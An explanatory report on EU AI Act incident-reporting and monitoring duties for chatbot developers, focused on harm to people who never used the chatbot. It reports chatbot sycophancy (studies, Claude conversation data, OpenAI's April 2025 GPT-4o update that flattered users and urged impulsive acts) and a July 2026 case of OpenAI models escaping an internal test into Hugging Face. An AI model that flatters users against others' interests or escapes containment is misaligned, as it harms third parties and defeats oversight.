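# Post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting duties for chatbot developers, and harm to people who are not users

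## What are these duties, and why do people who are not users matter?

Post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting duties come from product-safety law. Post-market monitoring requires a company to keep gathering information about how its product performs after customers start using it. Serious-incident reporting requires a company to tell a public authority when its product has led to a death, a grave injury or similarly serious damage. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, extends both duties to the developers of the most capable AI models, including the models behind the best-known chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

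Chatbots fit this scheme imperfectly. A developer hears mostly from its users, but an answer that pleases a user can harm someone who may never have opened the chatbot, such as a former partner who receives abusive messages, a schoolgirl whose face appears in a generated nude image, or the owner of a small website that an automated assistant floods with requests. Whether the duties can capture such harm depends partly on the legal texts and partly on who knows what happened and whom they can tell.

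### A seller's duties after the sale

The AI Act took much of its vocabulary from the law on goods. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall, withdrawal, market surveillance and the CE marking, which a maker uses to indicate that a product conforms to EU rules. It also defines a post-market monitoring system as everything providers do to "collect and review experience gained from the use" of the AI systems they have sold, so that they can spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

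The reasoning behind these duties is the same as for a pressure cooker or a heart valve. Tests before sale cover the uses that the maker thought of, and some faults appear only once many people use the product in ways nobody tried. Wei and Heim (2025) argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that this applies especially to AI models that can do many different tasks. New capabilities may emerge after release, and because people use such models in so many fields, the kinds of harm and the people harmed vary widely. Recital 155 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that some AI systems go on learning after sale. The recital concerns "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses such as border control, but its argument also applies fairly well to chatbots.

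Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused harm or a near miss that could have caused it. They distinguish between incident reporting for learning, which is meant to prevent the same thing from happening again, and reporting for accountability, which aims to make a company answer for harm through corrections or penalties. Few reporting systems achieve both, because a company that expects a fine for what it reports has a reason to report less.

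The EU has not clearly chosen between the two. In draft guidance on reporting for high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) lists timely correction by the authorities as one purpose, and transparency and public trust as others. Developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office, which, according to the European Commission, can also evaluate their models, demand information and impose sanctions. Reporting to a body that can punish them gives developers a motive to stay silent. Victims and their relatives do not share that motive, which is one reason reports from outside the company matter.

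### Developer, deployer, model and system

The Act assigns its duties by role, and the roles are easiest to see with a chatbot in mind.

A model is the trained network that produces the answers, and a system is the product that people use. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system with a chat window, standing instructions and filters, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was one of the models it used.

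The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", is the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. OpenAI is the developer of both the model GPT-4o and the system ChatGPT. A downstream provider builds a system on a model. The Act's definition includes companies that build on their own models, but the term is most useful for those that build on someone else's, such as a start-up that sells a children's homework helper that runs on a model from OpenAI or Google. If a parent complains about the homework helper, the complaint will probably go to the start-up, and the company that trained the model may never see it.

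A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its help page. Someone who asks a chatbot at home about a divorce is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act's scope rules, reproduced as of July 2026 in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also exempt private individuals from deployers' obligations. So a private user who harms someone with a chatbot's help has no duty under the Act to report it.

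The text covers the people affected by these systems in less detail. The scope article mentions "affected persons" in the Union, but Article 3 defines neither that phrase nor the word "user". "Non-user" is therefore not a legal category. In this report, it means any person or organisation that did not use the chatbot in the events at issue. For example, a mother with her own ChatGPT account is still a non-user with respect to her son's conversations.

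The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary text that developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains the practical detail on monitoring and reporting, and its first example of a monitoring method is collecting end-user feedback.

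### What a satisfied user does not reveal

Users usually give feedback on a chatbot by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, asking it to write an answer again, or complaining to customer support. These all require the person to have the answer on the screen or an account with the company. A woman who receives threats that her former husband drafted with a chatbot cannot rate or regenerate the chatbot's answer, and she may not know that a chatbot was involved.

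Less obviously, a rating may also be high when it should be low, because the user liked that the chatbot took their side against another person.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this under controlled conditions. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One set of queries came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models said the poster was not in the wrong 51% of the time on average.

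The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people read a hypothetical dilemma and either a flattering or a more critical answer. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who talked to the critical one. They still rated its answers 9% higher in quality. The effects on conviction and willingness were larger in the hypothetical experiment, at 62% and 28%. The flattering answers also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain these effects.

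The live study deliberately used low-stakes conflicts and measured intentions rather than conduct, and the other person in each conflict did not take part. A missing apology is also far from a serious incident. But the experiments do show that the version of a chatbot that users rate higher can do more harm to another person's interests, and a developer that looked only at the ratings would have preferred that version.

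Evidence from real conversations is less controlled but more concrete. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using a tool that summarises conversations without exposing individual ones. It looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to do so. In a separate dataset, from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than the baseline.

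In a small number of cases, users had visibly acted on what they read. In one cluster of about 50, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. In another cluster of similar size, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some of them sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and most continued to believe the theories. The people who received these messages had not used the chatbot, and they appear in the data only as the users described them, if at all.

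Sharma and colleagues show that a developer's own records can contain the conversation that precedes this kind of harm, along with a favourable rating from the user. They do not show that users approved of the harm. The finding about ratings concerns conversations with the potential to mislead, not specifically those in which a user went on to send something, and the method detects regret only when the user voices it in the same conversation.

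OpenAI relied on that rating when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it used to train the update. Some expert testers found that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but users in small trials liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their reactions. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

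User feedback also played some part in the repair. After the release, staff watched early use and internal signals, including user reports, and saw by the Sunday that something was wrong. Such feedback is worth collecting, but it includes nothing from the people the anger was aimed at.

### Who suffers the harm, and who reports it

Who suffers the harm and who tells the developer or an authority about it are separate questions, which the word "non-user" tends to blur. Combining the possible answers gives four situations, each with an invented example.

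| | A user reports | A non-user reports |
|---|---|---|
| A user suffers the harm | A man takes a dose that the chatbot recommended, ends up in hospital and complains through the app. | A mother finds conversations in which the chatbot encouraged her son to hurt himself, and writes to the developer. |
| A non-user suffers the harm | A woman follows the chatbot's advice on her father's medicines. He falls gravely ill, and she tells the developer. | A user attacks a stranger. The victim learns from the police that the attacker had planned it with a chatbot, and reports this. |

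Feedback buttons and customer support suit users who complain through the app. Even for harm to users, these channels are limited, because a user who has died cannot complain. Any report of the death that reaches the developer comes from a relative, a doctor, a journalist or some other non-user.

The woman with the sick father is a favourable example because she acted in good faith and has every reason to report what happened. Someone who used a chatbot to harass a colleague has a strong motive to stay silent. When a non-user is harmed and only the user could report it, the harm is reported only if the person who caused it is conscientious enough to do so.

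When neither the victim nor the person reporting the harm is a user, nobody has all the facts. The victim knows about the injury, but the conversation is in the developer's records under the attacker's account, and nothing there shows that the plan was carried out. A third party, in this example the police, has to connect the two. Physical products seldom have this problem to the same degree. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian, the car is still there for everyone to see.

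Wei and Heim conclude from the reporting systems of older industries that a system should take reports from more kinds of people when the relevant information is spread among them. A new kind of reporter may bring in incidents that nobody else had noticed, or add missing information about one that the authority already knows about. The table does not include harm that nobody reports, and there may be a good deal of it, because people who do not suspect that a chatbot was involved will not report the harm.

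### Three conditions

A duty captures harm to a non-user only if the harm meets the legal definition of a reportable event, the developer or an authority receives information about it, and someone is then required to act on that information.

Under the AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of a short list of grave outcomes, such as death or serious harm to a person's health. The unrepaired quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied fall well outside this definition, however many there are. A stranger's stab wounds are grave enough, but people could still dispute whether the chatbot led to them.

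A developer needs information about both the harm and its link to the chatbot. News of an assault is of little use unless something connects it to a conversation, and a disturbing conversation does not prove that anyone was harmed. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, signatories review sources such as police and media reports as well as user feedback, and make it easier for third parties to report incidents.

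The obligation to act is the easiest of the three to overlook. A company can publish an email address for worried relatives and never read the messages. Acting may mean investigating, correcting the model, or passing a report to the AI Office, and it matters whether the law requires each step or only permits it. In the case of the stranger, the police might hold the attacker's phone, with the whole conversation on it, for months. If they have no duty to inform the developer, and the developer has no duty to ask, a case that meets the definition can still go unreported.

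## Which EU duties bind which chatbot developer?

The AI Act imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents, one on developers of the most capable general-purpose models and one on providers of high-risk systems. A chatbot may fall under either, both or neither. If a user plans an attack on a stranger with a chatbot's help and carries it out, whether the developer must report it can depend on how large the underlying model is and what the company advertised the chatbot for.

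### Duties for models and duties for high-risk systems

Article 55 sets the duty for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk in any such model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to Prighter's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, these developers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

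Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's use. It does not mention post-market monitoring by name, but the Code of Practice turns this requirement into a commitment to monitor. These systemic risks are large ones. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the Commission's list: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that escapes human control, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The wording of the incident duty does not limit it to large risks. A developer could therefore aim most of its monitoring at weapons and cyberattacks and still have to report a single killing that met the definition of a serious incident.

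Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a post-market monitoring system that follows a written plan. Article 73 generally requires the same provider to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives this rule in the text as of 27 July 2026. The Commission's 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 expressly leaves out incident reports about models with systemic risk, which the Commission treats as a separate regime.

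The duty for models applies whatever product the model is used in, while the duties for high-risk systems depend on the product's purpose.

### Why an ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity check under the product laws in Annex I of the Act. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive fields. According to the law firm Reed Smith, these include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, and migration, asylum and border control. Annex III does not list general conversation, companionship or help with private messages.

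Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as its provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as falling outside that purpose. A general chatbot therefore does not become a high-risk system when a man uses it to stalk his former wife, even if the developer could easily have foreseen such use. Much of the harm that chatbots do to non-users comes from this kind of misuse.

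Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a chatbot as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the chatbot would count as high-risk. Excluding these uses in the terms of service would not help if the company's examples or sales material promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and notes that many providers advertise theirs for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

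The presumption may not last. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, it then extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be strictly binding, as Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Act Update*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

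If the presumption survives, it could matter a great deal to non-users. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report "any serious incident" and does not explicitly limit this duty to incidents that arise from the high-risk use. If a chatbot counts as high-risk because of its recruitment features, a literal reading would require its provider to report an assault that a user planned with the chatbot. Developers would probably argue for a narrower reading. They could also avoid the question by clearly excluding recruitment and the other listed uses in all their materials.

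### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but did not change the schedule for the duties for models. The dates below come from the amending text and from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

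| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 for models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce the duties for models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 to comply |
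| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on the Article 72 monitoring plan |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

The deadline for older models covers some well-known chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance, unless a later version counts as a new model.

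The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and the monitoring and reporting duties, Articles 72 and 73, are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that these duties have formally applied to systems in the product-law category since 2 August 2026. But the European Commission writes that the classification rules "and the corresponding obligations" have moved to the later dates. The Commission's reading seems better, because Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is in the postponed part.

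The Omnibus changed little in Articles 72 and 73. Article 72 had empowered the Commission to impose a harmonised template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must now issue guidance with a voluntary template instead, which gives providers more freedom in how they monitor. Article 73's wording stayed the same, but a new paragraph in Article 75 changes where some serious-incident reports go.

### Who supervises a developer's own chatbot, and what it can be fined

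Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Omnibus makes exceptions for some systems, including those tied to Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It also gives the AI Office sole charge of AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises both the model and the system for most leading chatbots.

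If such a chatbot counts as high-risk, its provider will send Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a chatbot contributes to a death in Poland and the developer has its European office in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but the provision doesn't require anyone to inform the Polish one. Under the ordinary rule in Article 73, the Polish authority would have received the report directly.

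This paragraph changes who receives the reports that a provider must already make. It does not create a reporting duty for chatbots that are not high-risk, even though the AI Office also supervises them.

The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaching the duties for models. According to Mondaq, the same ceiling applies to a developer that ignores a formal request for information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

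The AI Office can impose fines of the same size for breaches involving the systems it supervises, and fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading information. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to comply. For small mid-caps, the Omnibus's term for somewhat larger companies, fines for system breaches are capped at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million, while a large company with the same turnover would risk up to €15 million.

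### What signing the Code changes

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet binding duties. Article 55 allows developers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. Developers that follow neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The European Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, but it has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A company that meets such a standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must start by assuming that it complies. The AI Omnibus states that codes confer no such presumption, so it removed the Commission's power to approve them through a formal implementing act. In theory, a signatory could therefore follow the Code and still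 breach Article 55. Even so, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. The safety chapter matters to fewer companies than that, because it is relevant only to those with a systemic-risk model, and the list includes smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias.

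Meta has not signed the Code. It refused in 2025 on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) also noted that no Chinese developers had signed, and none had joined by September. Article 55 still binds these companies if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU.

Signatories to the Code commit to making it easier for third parties, including non-users, to report incidents. Article 55 does not mention third parties, so a company that has not signed could propose tracking incidents solely through its own records, and the Commission would have to decide whether that was adequate.

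### Model updates and changed instructions

Developers often change their chatbots by retraining the model or rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The duty to report serious incidents applies whether the behaviour behind an incident dates from the original release or from a later update.

It is less clear whether the change itself obliges the developer to do anything. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must repeat their full risk assessment if the conditions under which they judged the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if the model's use or its integration into AI systems has changed substantially or soon will.

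An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 could meet the first test, because it changed how the model behaved. But the test concerns systemic risk, so flattery counts only if it amounts to something like harmful manipulation on a large scale. The developer is the first to judge this, and may decide that only the tone has changed.

A new system prompt can fall under the continuing duty because it is part of how the developer integrates the model into a product, even though it does not change the model itself and Article 55 does not mention prompts. Signatories must also monitor their own systems that run on their models, including the chatbot with its current instructions. Whether a change is "substantial" should depend on its effect rather than its length, because a single line telling a chatbot always to take the user's side could alter millions of conversations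 about other people. However, when a downstream provider writes the prompt, the company that trained the model may never learn that the prompt has changed.

Updates also matter for high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, because these systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recruitment chatbot launched in 2026 could therefore stay exempt from Articles 72 and 73 well past December 2027 if its maker didn't significantly change the design, but few chatbot makers are likely to go long without such a change.

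### Four developers

A company's duties under these rules depend on whether it is the model's provider, whether that model carries systemic risk, and whether the finished product has a high-risk purpose. The table applies these criteria to four invented companies.

| Company | Article 55 | Articles 72 and 73 | Supervisor of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory with its own chatbot | Yes | Only if the chatbot counts as high-risk | AI Office |
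| Start-up building on the laboratory's model | No, but the laboratory remains bound | Only if its product has a high-risk purpose | National authority |
| Companion app on the company's own small model | No | Normally no | AI Office if the model is general-purpose, otherwise a national authority |
| Company fine-tuning an open model | Normally no | Only if its product has a high-risk purpose | Usually a national authority |

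Article 55 already requires the laboratory to report serious incidents, because it trained a model that exceeds the threshold. The high-risk duties would also apply from December 2027 if the Commission kept its presumption about broadly marketed systems and the laboratory continued to advertise its chatbot for every kind of work.

Suppose the start-up sells a homework helper. It did not train the model, so Article 55 does not bind it, and explaining fractions to a child at home is not a high-risk purpose. If the start-up also sells a version that schools use to grade essays, that version falls under the education heading of Annex III, and the start-up will have to monitor it and report serious incidents. The pupils whose essays it grades may never have used it.

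The laboratory's duty covers incidents that its model causes inside the homework helper, but the laboratory depends on the start-up to learn of them. The start-up has a right to complain to the AI Office if it believes that the laboratory has broken the rules, as Mondaq explains. That right does not oblige the start-up to pass on a parent's complaint.

The companion app's company owes no incident report to anyone under the Act, because its model is far below the threshold and companionship is not an Annex III use. That might change if the app inferred emotions from the user's voice or face, because Annex III lists emotion recognition. The AI Office will supervise the app if the company's small model is a general-purpose one, but this supervision does not create a duty to report incidents.

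A company that fine-tunes an open model takes a model anybody can download and trains it further, usually on a modest amount of new material. This does not normally make the company the provider of a model with systemic risk, although a large enough modification could. The original developer remains bound by Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk, but it never receives the fine-tuned copy's conversations because the copy runs on someone else's computers. If the company turns the model into a tool for screening job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

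### Harm that no developer has to report

The companion app is the clearest gap in the AI Act's incident duties. If its chatbot encourages a man to attack his sister and he injures her, the app's maker does not have to report the attack, even if the sister sends it the conversation. If he had used the laboratory's chatbot and caused the same injuries, the laboratory would have to report the attack once it knew of it, provided the event met the definition of a serious incident. Criminal law and liability law may still apply in the app's case. The same gap exists for a product built on a small open model, as long as its purpose is not high-risk.

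Generated sexual images are a partial exception. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans systems intended to produce such images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly do so, whatever the size of the model. The AI Omnibus requires those safeguards to include a way to correct "observed or reported misuse", so a complaint from the person pictured carries some legal weight even if she never used the system. The provider must correct the misuse, but the ban does not require it to report the misuse to an authority.

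Job applicants face a gap in reporting duties that should close with time. An applicant whom a chatbot wrongly screens out is a non-user, and the Act provides for monitoring and incident reporting in recruitment. But on the Commission's reading of the timetable, the provider of the recruitment tool has no duty to report before 2 December 2027. Until then, only Article 55 could require a report, and only if the tool runs on a model with systemic risk and the model's developer learns what happened.

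## When does harm to someone who never used the chatbot count as a serious incident?

Harm to a non-user counts as a serious incident if it meets the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which does not require the injured person to have used the AI system. If a user stabs a stranger, the stranger is "a person" under the definition just as the user is. Non-users have more difficulty with the other requirements, which are that the harm was grave, that something went wrong with an AI system, and that this led to the harm. A developer can dispute each requirement because the Act explains few of the terms in the definition.

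### The definition and the draft guidance

Article 3(49) covers an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system when it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) an infringement of obligations in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
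- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Point (a) does not restrict who the person is, and point (d) does not restrict whose property it is.

The fullest official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), published in September 2025 for providers of high-risk systems. Companies could comment until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission had apparently not published one by early December 2026, and it has less reason to hurry now that the AI Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules. The draft is unfinished and has ellipses in several places where further examples should go.

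The draft leaves out Article 55, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so a chatbot developer cannot rely on the draft. But the Commission also enforces Article 55 and will probably not interpret the same words very differently there.

The examples in the European Commission's draft suggest that harm to non-users can count as a serious incident. Its examples of indirect harm include a patient whose doctor relies on a faulty image analysis, another patient whom a system wrongly classes as low-risk, a borrower whom a credit-scoring system marks as unreliable, and job candidates whom a recruitment system rejects because of their gender or ethnicity. In each case, someone other than the person harmed uses the system.

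### When has something gone wrong?

The Act does not define "incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition of "serious incident" are undefined or vague, and that companies have widely criticised this.

In its draft, the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The Commission also wants to align its approach with that of the OECD, which defines an AI incident more broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm.

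The difference matters for chatbots that agree too readily. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are poisoning him, the chatbot agrees, and he attacks one of them. The developer could argue that the chatbot worked as intended, because it was trained to be supportive and the man liked its answers. That argument fails under the OECD's definition, because using the chatbot contributed to the harm.

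The argument may fail under the Commission's definition too. A model that reinforces delusions falls short of its stated performance if the developer's documentation says it does not reinforce them. A company that withdraws an update because it flatters people, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, would also struggle to argue that the update worked as intended. However, under this test, a model is less likely to fall short if its developer promises little about its behaviour.

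The broader reading seems better for Article 55. Recital 115 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and does not mention a defect. The test in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is likewise whether the involvement of the developer's model led to the harm. But the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording. If the EU's Court of Justice decided that "incident" means a deviation from planned performance, signatories could rely on that narrower meaning.

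### An incident of a system or of a model?

The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems (Article 3(49)), as the European Commission acknowledges in its draft, but Article 55 applies to developers of models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap by interpreting the Act. The AI Office treats any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model as a serious incident if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in points (a) to (d). The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers.

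The Commission's reading is more convincing because Article 55 expressly requires developers of models to report serious incidents, and that duty would have no effect if a model could not have one. A developer facing a fine could still object that the legislature carefully distinguished models from systems and defined serious incidents only for systems, and that a penalty needs a clear legal basis.

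The dispute makes little difference to someone harmed through a finished chatbot, because the chatbot is a system and the model is part of it. It matters more when a model does damage before its developer has built it into a product for the public. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) considers that incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future ones may not be, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

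### What "indirectly leads to" means

The European Commission proposes that an incident or malfunction causes a harm if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or would probably not have occurred. The harm can be indirect, and another person's decision can come between the malfunction and the harm. In the Commission's examples, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis or an employer rejects a candidate after an AI system's error, and the error still counts as a cause.

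The phrase "in its concrete form" helps victims because the test is only whether a violent man would have attacked this person, at this time and in this way, without the chatbot. It doesn't matter that he might have attacked somebody sooner or later anyway.

The AI Office's Code requires a signatory to report harm if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even without proof of causation. This lower standard matters when the victim never used the chatbot, because the developer will rarely know enough about what happened to the victim to be certain of the cause.

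But the harm must actually occur. If the police stop the man on his way to the neighbour's house, the event is a near miss. The Code treats near misses as background to include in a report about a serious incident, and doesn't require separate reports for them.

#### Users who mean to do harm

Many people who hurt non-users with a chatbot's help do so on purpose. The most important dispute for victims is probably whether this misuse can be an incident "of" the system.

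Both sides can cite the European Commission's draft, which would count harm that arises from a system's intended purpose or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but not harm due to users' "wrong, unexpected use". A developer would stress the exclusion and argue that a man who asks for help with a threatening letter is responsible for the threat, and that few people would expect a telephone company to report every threat made by phone. If developers had to report every serious crime in which the offender had consulted a chatbot, the AI Office might also receive more reports than it could review.

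Victims can answer that much of this misuse is foreseeable and expected. If a developer forbids threats in its terms of use and trains its model to refuse them, it has evidently foreseen that people will ask for them. When the model helps anyway, a safeguard has failed, which fits the Commission's description of a malfunction. The AI Office's Code supports this view by requiring signatories' reports to analyse the root cause of the incident, including any "failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". That requirement would make little sense if getting around the safeguards took the event out of the definition.

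The victims' argument is strong when the model gave help that its safeguards should have blocked, such as instructions for tracking a former partner's phone. It is much weaker when the request looked harmless. If a stalker asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a short letter to his former wife's employer, the request gives no sign of his purpose, and he would probably send the letter without the chatbot's help.

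### Which harms are grave enough?

The European Commission takes its list of serious harms to health largely from guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening injuries, hospital stays, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, and serious psychological disease, meaning disease that keeps a person from significant life activities such as day-to-day functioning.

The AI Office's Code adds the words "mental and/or physical" to serious harm to health, so signatories must count serious mental harm as well as bodily injury. If a user stalks a woman with a chatbot's help and she develops post-traumatic stress so severe that she cannot work, her illness should qualify. Fear and a few weeks of bad sleep probably would not, although they are real harms.

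Point (c), which covers infringements of fundamental rights, is the only one of the four points without the word "serious". But under the European Commission's reading, an infringement would be reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The Commission's examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. The Commission reasons that without this filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action.

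The significance requirement has some basis in the Act, because the term the Act defines is "serious incident". The large-scale requirement is harder to justify, because a single infringement can be grave and point (c) does not mention numbers. The AI Office's Code repeats point (c) without either condition, so a signatory that followed the Code literally would have to report an infringement that affected one person. The AI Office may well apply the Commission's two conditions to Article 55 too, but it has not clearly said so.

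Unfair treatment counts as a serious incident only if somebody has broken an obligation in EU law that protects a fundamental right. This excludes much of the unkind or one-sided advice that chatbots give.

The European Commission considers property damage serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission would also consider whether the damage is permanent and how it affects people's livelihoods. These criteria fit a burnt-out van better than lost savings. If a widow loses €40,000 to a fraudster using a chatbot-written script, the loss clearly affects her livelihood, but her savings have no purchase price to compare it with.

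A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include destroyed equipment that cannot readily be replaced and patient records that nobody can reliably restore. If automated requests took a hospital's booking system offline for a day, the disruption would probably fail this test. The incident would still count under point (a) if a patient died or suffered serious harm as a result.

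The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the serious incidents listed in Article 3(49). The European Commission bases this addition on Article 55's other duties, which are to mitigate systemic risks and protect the model. It describes the breaches as "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". One example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

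The AI Office's Code seems to go further, because it covers any serious breach that resulted from the involvement of a signatory's model. Under that wording, a company counts as a victim if a criminal uses a chatbot to help break into its network, even if nobody at the company has ever used the chatbot. Under the guidelines, by contrast, a developer could argue that the attack concerned the victim's network rather than the model.

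### Does harm outside the EU count?

Suppose a user in Ohio kills a neighbour after months of conversations with a chatbot that people in France also use. The AI Act does not clearly settle whether the developer must report the killing to the AI Office.

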